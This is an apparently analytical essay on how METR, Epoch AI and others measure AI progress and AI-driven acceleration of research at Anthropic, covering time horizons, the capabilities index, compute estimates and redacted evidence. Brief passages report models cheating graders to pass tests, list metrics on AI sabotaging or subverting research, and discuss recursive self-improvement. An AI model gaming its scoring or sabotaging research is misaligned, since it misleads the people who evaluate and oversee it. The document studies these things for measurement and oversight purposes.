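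Anthropic saw a list of METR's criticisms on 25 March and a draft of the review on 14 April. Such exchanges help catch mistakes, but readers can't tell whether METR also softened its language. They have reason to wonder, given what METR and Redwood admitted about how they edited their August report on OpenAI.

METR published two versions of the May review. The updated one dropped two criticisms, including the miscounted answer, because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. Someone who read only that version would conclude that METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence. METR (2026) rightly recommended that people refer to the original.

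An evaluator can also leave out an important question. METR did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons or judge whether Anthropic was right to keep some evidence private, and it said so openly. Sometimes nobody asks for a review. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August risk report but had not.

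Unpublished work is the hardest problem to detect. If METR started ten assessments and abandoned the two that looked worst for its partners, readers would see eight honest reports. There is no public evidence that METR has done this, and pre-registration would make such omissions much easier to notice.

### What a study of AI trackers would need

There seems to be no published study that compares AI trackers' findings by their source of funding. Oostrom's method would be a good starting point. A researcher could collect the scores that several testers gave the same models on the same benchmark, and estimate

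score = model + tester + c × tie + error

The first term is how good the model is, and the second is how generous the tester usually is. The tie equals 1 if the tester had a relationship with that model's developer at the time, and 0 if not. The researcher wants to know c, the number of points the relationship adds.

Epoch AI's test of Grok 4, which xAI paid for, could provide one data point. Suppose Epoch AI usually scores models 3 points lower than another tester does, but scored Grok 4 one point higher. This would suggest that the payment added 4 points, though chance could easily cause a difference that large for a single model.

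The main difficulty is getting enough data. If the gap between two testers' scores typically varies by 5 points from model to model, a researcher would need about 100 models with a financial tie and 100 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect. Detecting a 5-point effect would take only about 16 of each. Trackers could therefore discover a large bias within a few years, but a small one might go undetected for much longer.

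METR's record would be particularly hard to use because the only three assessments it does not mark as partnerships were all of Chinese models. If METR wrote more harshly about those three, nobody could tell whether the reason was the lack of a partnership or something about the models.

The researcher would also need details that trackers often leave out, such as the value of contracts and free tokens, the exact version of each model, and the computing power the tester used. Otherwise a difference in test settings could look like bias. To study wording, people could judge whether the conclusions matched the results after all names had been removed. This would test for the gap between results and conclusions that Cochrane found in drug trials.

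An experiment would be more convincing. A common fund could assign evaluators to models at random and pay a second team to repeat one in five tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat. Developers would have to agree to this for unreleased models, but a donor could pay for it now on released models without asking them.

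## What public data and released models can establish

Anyone can buy access to a released AI model and test it, and much information about chips, data centres and company finances is public. An organisation that uses only these sources does not need a developer's invitation or have to agree to redactions. It can measure how capable released models are and, less exactly, how fast they are improving. Finding out whether AI is speeding up its own development is much harder, because most of the evidence is inside the companies.

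### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed experts on tasks from two existing collections and on 66 shorter new ones, and gave AI models the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that shows how the chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. If h is the model's 50% horizon, t is the time a person needs and β is the slope, then

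P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. For an 80% chance, the task has to be ln(4) / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, so it has to be one that a person can do in about 12 minutes.

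Real models can be less consistent than that. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success but only one hour at 80%. Those figures are nearly four doublings apart, which implies a slope of about 0.36. The one-hour figure is more useful for deciding whether to leave the model unsupervised.

The formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models improved steadily, the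 growth of their horizons would seem to speed up as they entered the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down as they left it. A tracker could mistake this property of the tasks for a change in the pace of AI progress.

### Why the trend is more reliable than the horizons

METR's time horizons have doubled every seven months over the long run, but they have grown faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

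The horizons depend on how long people take to complete the tasks, which METR knows only roughly. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact, leaving out everyone who failed. For some tasks nobody succeeded, so METR had to estimate a time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

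The doubling time is more stable because a shared error cancels out. If every human time is too long by a factor k, METR multiplies every horizon by k, and

log₂(kH) = log₂(k) + log₂(H)

This moves the whole line up without changing its slope. An error does not cancel out if it affects one model more than others or grows with the length of the task.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR made one such error by using stronger people on its harder tasks. Suppose the measured horizon grows from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, doubling every four months. If the people who did the 16-hour tasks were unusually good, and ordinary experts would have needed 32 hours, the true horizon would have doubled five times, or once every 3.2 months. METR could settle this by releasing more data about the people it timed.

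### Too few long tasks

By 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks. METR said in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the tasks behind its original time horizons had mostly taken people eight hours or less. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and that METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

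The uncertainty grows quickly because a few successes on the longest tasks can change the estimate substantially. Suppose a set has only ten long tasks, each of 16 hours, and the slope is 0.6 as before. Based on those tasks alone, a model that solves six has a horizon of about 26 hours, and one that solves eight has a horizon of about 79 hours. If a model solves all ten, the results give no upper limit on its horizon.

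METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to pay people to do them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. METR can afford this now that it has $71 million in commitments, but the new tasks could become too easy for the models within a year.

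Cheating creates even more uncertainty. Models sometimes pass a test by tricking the scoring program, and an evaluator has to decide how to count those runs. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The lowest value must come from counting every cheating run as a failure, and the highest from counting them all as successes. The middle value presumably leaves those runs out.

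The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR was right to publish all three values, because an evaluator that wanted to please or alarm someone could do so without falsifying any results, by choosing one scoring rule and publishing only that number.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Most of METR's original tasks had answers that a computer could check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that this makes them a poor guide to real work, and points out that they involve no other agents, rarely limit the model's resources and rarely penalise mistakes. METR had already acknowledged these differences. Witkin adds that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers.

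This conclusion seems too strong, since a model that can complete day-long programming tasks is more useful than one that can't. But his criticism of the tasks also applies to the trend. Developers train models by rewarding answers that a computer can check, so models may improve faster on METR's tasks than on work that needs judgement.

METR's newest tests suggest that this gap is real. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November evaluations of public models on skills relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On tasks with checkable answers, some capabilities were still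 improving exponentially.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI to argue that AI is progressing much more slowly on real work than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He reports that this was true of the length of internal research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete at 80% success between June and October 2026. Those extrapolations could be wrong even if METR's measurements were right. Naam also relies on figures that OpenAI chose to release and that outsiders can't check. Still, data on real research tasks are more relevant to the question of acceleration than another programming benchmark.

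### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI doesn't have to time people to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its basic form, the index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores. Models do not all have to take the same tests. If models A and B took one benchmark and models B and C took another, Epoch AI can compare A with C through B.

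Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 73%, one at 170 scores 88%, and one at 180 scores only 95%. Near the top, small differences in score correspond to large differences in capability, and a few errors in the answer key could affect scores more than differences in ability do. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks.

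Stewart reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record score of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. Scores have risen faster since developers introduced reasoning models in late 2024, and Fable 5.2 scored above even that faster trend. Stewart cautions that this is only one data point.

One model can beat the trend for many reasons. When Claude Mythos seemed to do so in the spring of 2026, Todd considered these explanations:

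- The result was a fluke.
- Anthropic had been behind on the index and was catching up.
- Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which it could not keep doing.
- AI had learned general skills that made long tasks much easier.
- AI was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

He thought the most plausible explanations were chance, catching up and extra compute. The choice of benchmarks also mattered. Outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's index, but on Anthropic's own version of the index it represented about six months of progress in two months.

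### How far to trust the index

Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the new method gives better-justified ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Stewart reports a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A ranking would put Astra above both models without showing that its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is less certain. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

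Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found a weakness in how the new method handles perfect scores. The formula never quite reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply unlimited capability and must be replaced with a slightly lower number. With a slope of 0.1, replacing it with 99% puts the model 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 69 points above. A model's results on other benchmarks reduce this effect, but less so if several of those scores are also perfect.

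Some scores in the index also come from developers. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that companies may leave out weak results or report them selectively. OpenAI reported a score of 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, a benchmark OpenAI largely owns. Epoch AI measured less than half that for the released model. A tracker can reduce this problem by running the tests itself, though it then has to pay for the computing.

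Benchmark scores may show which model is better without showing how much better. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that, if so, the scores can't show whether progress is accelerating. Suppose three successive models score 10, 20 and 30. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900. The models stay in the same order, but steady progress now looks like acceleration, and we can't tell from the ranking which scale is right.

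Checking several metrics for the same change can partly establish whether AI progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three metrics but not on WeirdML V2, for which it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three metrics mostly covered programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The results are therefore good evidence of acceleration in those fields, but weak evidence about AI in general.

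A high score on the ECI doesn't mean a model can do a job to an employer's standard either. In November, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it sets for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were at the top of the ECI.

### Estimating computing power and spending

Epoch AI also estimates what developers put into AI progress, mainly computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent: the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI is the easiest case because it has disclosed how much electrical power its computing uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes the calculation:

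1. Start with OpenAI's power figure for the end of 2025, 1.9 gigawatts.
2. Adjust for what the figure might include. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that it covers only computing equipment and a 10% chance that it includes the rest of the data centre, such as cooling.
3. Divide the power among different chips according to what Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing for a delay before new chips start work.
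4. Convert each kind of chip into H100-equivalents.

The amount of computing a gigawatt can support depends heavily on the mix of chips. A gigawatt can run about 690,000 H100s or about 480,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s. Each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s, so the GB200s provide about 76% more computing for the same power.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. As a check, it also used a fairly different method, working backwards from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, and got a similar figure, 1.64 million.

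The two methods agree less about growth. For the end of 2024, the power method gives 384,000 and the spending method gives 506,000. So OpenAI's computing grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power method, but only about 3.2-fold by the spending method. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so neither figure is clearly wrong. But someone asking whether extra computing explains faster improvement in OpenAI's models would get a different answer from each method.

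Estimates for other companies are rougher. For the end of 2024, Epoch AI had no power figure for Anthropic, so it used press reports of cloud spending. It estimated that Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year and paying about $1.95 an hour for each H100-equivalent. That would rent 209,000 of them around the clock:

$3.58 billion / ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000

Epoch AI based its estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025 mainly on a memo that OpenAI had written for investors, which put the figure at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI has reasons to misjudge or misdescribe its main rival, so Epoch AI widened its error range. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but it reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips, or growth late in the year, might explain the difference.

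Google DeepMind's chip supply is even harder to estimate, because Google has a vast number of chips and doesn't say how many its AI researchers can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives a range of about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* treats the figures for OpenAI and xAI as the best known.

Spending is now easier to track at companies whose accounts become public. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, which should make its spending easier to follow because listed companies have to publish regular accounts. But accounts don't usually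 separate computing for research from computing for serving customers.

Trackers can also use revenue, which Todd likes because it is harder to game than a benchmark. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, after tripling in 2024 and more than quadrupling in 2025. This looks like acceleration, but You and Bye point out that revenue can grow because models improve or because more customers adopt existing ones. Even if AI stopped improving, revenue would probably keep rising for a while.

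### Fourteen signs of automated AI research

Better models and bigger budgets are only indirect evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics to study this more directly. The metrics cover how much of the research AI does, how this affects progress, and whether people can still oversee the work. The table shows how far outsiders could measure each metric, judging by what it requires.

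| Metric | Can an outsider measure it? |
|---|---|
| 1. AI performance on AI research tasks | Yes, for released models |
| 2. Performance of people, AI and mixed teams on those tasks | Yes, for released models |
| 3. Whether a company's safeguards would catch an AI sabotaging research | No |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Yes, for released models |
| 5. Fall in the computing needed for a given level of performance | Roughly |
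| 6. Staff views on how much AI helps them | No |
| 7. Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | No |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | No |
| 9. Defects in AI-generated research work, with and without human review | No |
| 10. Real attempts by AI to subvert research | No |
| 11. Number of researchers and differences in their performance | Numbers only, roughly |
| 12. How a company divides its computing among activities | Roughly |
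| 13. Computing's share of research spending | Roughly |
| 14. What AI may do without human approval | No |

Outsiders can measure three of the 14 on released models, make rough estimates of four more, and learn about the other seven only from the companies. Chan and colleagues recommend that outside organisations start with headcount and how companies divide their computing. Public LinkedIn profiles show roughly how many researchers a company employs, and Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI.

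Estimates from public data can be very rough. One example is computing's share of research spending, which should rise as AI takes over work from people. For Anthropic, Epoch AI has had to rely on press reports of the company's own projections, and it can't separate staff costs from other expenses. It therefore can't calculate the ratio of computing to labour, which the metric is meant to track.

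Even an exact figure could be hard to interpret. A company may employ fewer researchers because AI is replacing them or because it is short of money, and it may employ more because AI has made each researcher more valuable. Computing's share of spending could rise because of automation, but also because chips became more expensive or the company decided to train a larger model. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several metrics together.

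The more informative metrics are internal to the companies. If researchers used to spend most of their day writing code and now spend it checking code written by AI, that is strong evidence of automation. So is a shift of computing from customers to the company's own AI agents. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling every month. Outsiders can make such an estimate only with figures on internal use, which most developers don't publish.

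Companies' reports may still need outside checks. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate how far it has automated its research because it fears government intervention. A company seeking investment might prefer to overstate it.

### What released models hide

A developer's best released model sets a minimum for what the developer can build, but it doesn't show how much better the internal models are or whether the gap is growing.

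This gap can make progress appear to speed up or slow down when nothing has changed inside the company. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by exactly one point a month, and the developer releases each model six months after finishing it. If it cuts the delay to three months over the next year, the public will see 15 months of progress in 12, or 15 points instead of 12. If the delay had instead grown from three months to six, the public would have seen only nine points. More generally,

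months of progress visible in a year = 12 − increase in the delay

A constant delay before release would not distort the measured rate of progress, but it would hide any change in that rate for a while. If the company doubled its speed of research in April and always waited six months to release a model, outsiders would not see the first effects until October. They would then need several more models to tell a faster trend from a single good release.

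Anthropic is the clearest example of how released models can give an incomplete picture of progress. Thezvi notes that the public models alone were consistent with Mythos being a one-off jump and progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's November assessment also included three internal models that were better than any released one. Thezvi argues that a one-off jump no longer fitted the data once these unreleased models were included.

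The estimated speedup changed much less. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it rose from 1.7 times, in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9 times. The new estimate had a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The internal models mattered mainly because they showed that the faster progress had continued.

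Even a perfect record of every model would not show why progress had accelerated, and working that out takes many assumptions. Todd gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring of 2026 made them about four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the true figure was about 1.6 times. Because research also needs computing power, Todd estimated that this gain would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

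If the speed of progress depends on researchers' productivity raised to a fixed power, Todd's figures imply a power of about 0.39 (1.6^0.39 ≈ 1.2). Staff who were four times as productive would then speed up progress about 1.7 times, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of less than double. The disagreement about productivity therefore changes the estimated speedup from barely noticeable to large. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement from benchmark scores, because a 1.2-fold speedup caused by AI looks the same as one caused by more chips, better data or newly hired researchers.

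The same problem would affect any promise to slow down. A company could release models less often while its internal research continued at full speed. The ECI and METR's public time horizons would then show slower progress, and a tracker that relied on them might wrongly conclude that the company had kept its promise.

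## What access inside a company adds

From August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal records to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best test so far of what outsiders can learn from access inside a company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders could have detected something close to the doubling from released models, but not its cause. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the explanation on trust.

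### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

METR's summary of what it saw, quoted by thezvi, covers much that outsiders can't learn any other way. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing used for different kinds of training, past gains in the efficiency of algorithms and data, and records of which employees had contributed to which advances. It also saw how much code people had merged, how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents, and internal surveys about how much AI helped. It held about 15 interviews with staff, on a set range of topics that excluded the most sensitive ones.

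Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often, collected data for it, ran analyses and commented on its work. METR believes that nobody at the company knows more about measuring acceleration than they do. Their help probably made the assessment much better, but it also meant METR relied on Anthropic's staff to find and prepare evidence about Anthropic.

METR did not test the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to them. METR's main estimate therefore relied on Anthropic's own scores, and METR could have missed a mistake or a flattering choice of test settings. It could guard against this by rerunning a random sample of Anthropic's benchmarks, much as the engineering colleges rechecked auditors' readings in Gujarat.

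Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. This was a loss because outsiders can estimate that division only very roughly. The team member who had discussed a job with Anthropic received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work.

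### About twice as fast

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Those numbers only describe how uncertain METR's staff were after seeing all the evidence, although thezvi presents them as a confidence interval.

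The figure METR calculated comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r₁ is the number of points the index gained per year before October 2025, and r₂ is the number it has gained per year since, then

acceleration = r₂ / r₁

METR's main estimate of this ratio is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean that progress had hardly accelerated, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

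The ratio depends on the earlier period as much as the recent one. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards. If Anthropic's normal rate was 14 points and the earlier period was unusually slow, it would now be progressing only about 1.4 times as fast as normal. METR lists an unusually slow start among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

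METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks and so scores higher on its own index than on Epoch AI's. This would exaggerate the acceleration only if that advantage had grown since October 2025.

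The unreleased models changed the estimate only slightly, but they showed that the faster progress had continued. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR had data on three recent unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026.

METR also learned when most Anthropic employees could first use each unreleased model, so it could place those models on the timeline. Using internal dates removes the distortion caused by changes in how long companies wait before releasing a model, as long as the chart dates older models the same way.

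### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Access helped METR much more in studying what caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more computing power, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An outsider could hardly have ruled out that cause, since Epoch AI has had to estimate Anthropic's computing power from press reports and a rival's memo.

The evidence against other causes is weaker. Rodriguez reports that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Yet one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR judges that other causes played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It calls this figure substantially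 uncertain.

If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, it did not double the pace by itself. Suppose METR means 80% of the extra speed. Taking Anthropic's earlier rate as 1 and its current rate as 2, AI contributed 0.8, and without it the rate would have been 1.2. AI therefore made progress 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. More generally, if a is the acceleration and f is AI's share of it, then

speed-up from AI = a / (1 + (1 − f)(a − 1))

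With the same 80% share, AI's speed-up would be about 1.2 if the overall acceleration was 1.3, and about 2.1 if it was 3. The earlier rate already included some help from AI, so a comparison with a rate without AI would give higher figures.

Anthropic's staff gave far higher numbers for their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

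Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, for an employee to be four times as productive, AI would have to be as useful as getting four hours of work done in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Few people voting with an emoji will have applied that standard. In another survey, by METR (2026), people reported a median threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

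Code is easier to count, but the counts are hard to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the increase still implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. As an illustration, if output rose with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code would mean twice the output. In July, others at METR already disagreed with Kwa about how much AI was helping Anthropic.

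The interviews gave a more believable picture of how AI helps. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. AI mostly assisted people, and METR reported that it could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. However, researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon could.

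### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of important evidence it had seen but could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, this evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

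The redactions made some findings much harder to assess than others. Readers can see the AECI estimate, its confidence interval and the results of METR's alternative analyses, which is enough to form an opinion. They have much less information for judging AI's 80% share.

Readers have the least information for judging METR's finding about bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or of computing for experiments, which could stop progress from accelerating further. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers can't tell what changed METR's view, or whether more information would have changed it again.

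Forecasts of runaway progress depend heavily on this finding. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks. METR was more cautious and said it might be missing important bottlenecks. Rodriguez reports that the assessment changed the minds of some experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further off. Those experts largely had to trust METR's account.

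METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and METR admits this is "much more than would be ideal". It also notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

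### Whether Anthropic should have published more

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

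The roadmap argument is convincing for technical methods but weaker for quantities. If Anthropic said, for example, that its algorithms had become three times as efficient in a year, rivals would learn that such a gain was possible but not how to achieve it. McCandlish's reasoning would also justify the most secrecy when progress was accelerating fastest, which is when the public most needs evidence. The commercial reason was unusually strong in November because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

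Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own views, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Scientists would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could judge the difficult questions of interpretation for themselves.

Cotra expected companies to learn enough about one another's safety practices to copy what worked. She also wanted scientists outside the companies to help set standards, because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from faster development. Published evidence would also let people tell competent evaluators from lenient ones. She accepted that some redactions were unavoidable. METR's Hugging Face report left out its prompts and code, for instance, but she thought a careful reader could interpret it about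 as well as she could.

That is not true of the November assessment, which METR concedes does not achieve "evidence transparency". Part of Cotra's argument fits this subject badly, because companies that copied a better way of monitoring AI agents would make everyone safer, while companies that copied whatever doubled Anthropic's pace would speed up progress everywhere. Her argument about judging evaluators still applies. A careless evaluator with the same access could have published an equally convincing report, and readers could have judged it only by the evaluator's reputation.

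Anthropic could answer much of this criticism by showing METR's full report to a second group of assessors under the same confidentiality rules. thezvi goes further, suggesting that Congress subpoena the company. Either step would allow others to check METR's judgement without publishing a roadmap, though most outside scientists still couldn't see the evidence. McCandlish said that Anthropic was still assessing the pros and cons of the redactions. He also described the assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators. The company has promised narrower redactions for those evaluators, so their reports should be easier to check if it keeps that promise.

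### Anthropic's public and private estimates

METR also found that what Anthropic told the public differed from what it wrote in private. In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's safety policy treats a doubling as an early-warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps by that point to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development.

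Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

In a companion to its main assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

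The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but did not show how close that guess was to the threshold. In the company's defence, Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had publicly lowered its confidence in the claim because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to show further gains. Anthropic also gave METR the private version, and outsiders could not have learned of the difference without it, even by testing released models.

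The table compares the main estimates of the speed-up.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 | Anthropic's judgement |
| Anthropic's private risk report, August 2026 | 1.97 | METR's calculation from one of Anthropic's indicators |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's estimate |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | AECI, without the newest unreleased models |
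| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | AECI, including unreleased models |
| METR's analysis of all developers | 1.4 | Index scores for models from all developers |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |

These figures agree fairly well, but nearly all of them rely on data that Anthropic collected, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent measurements would be.

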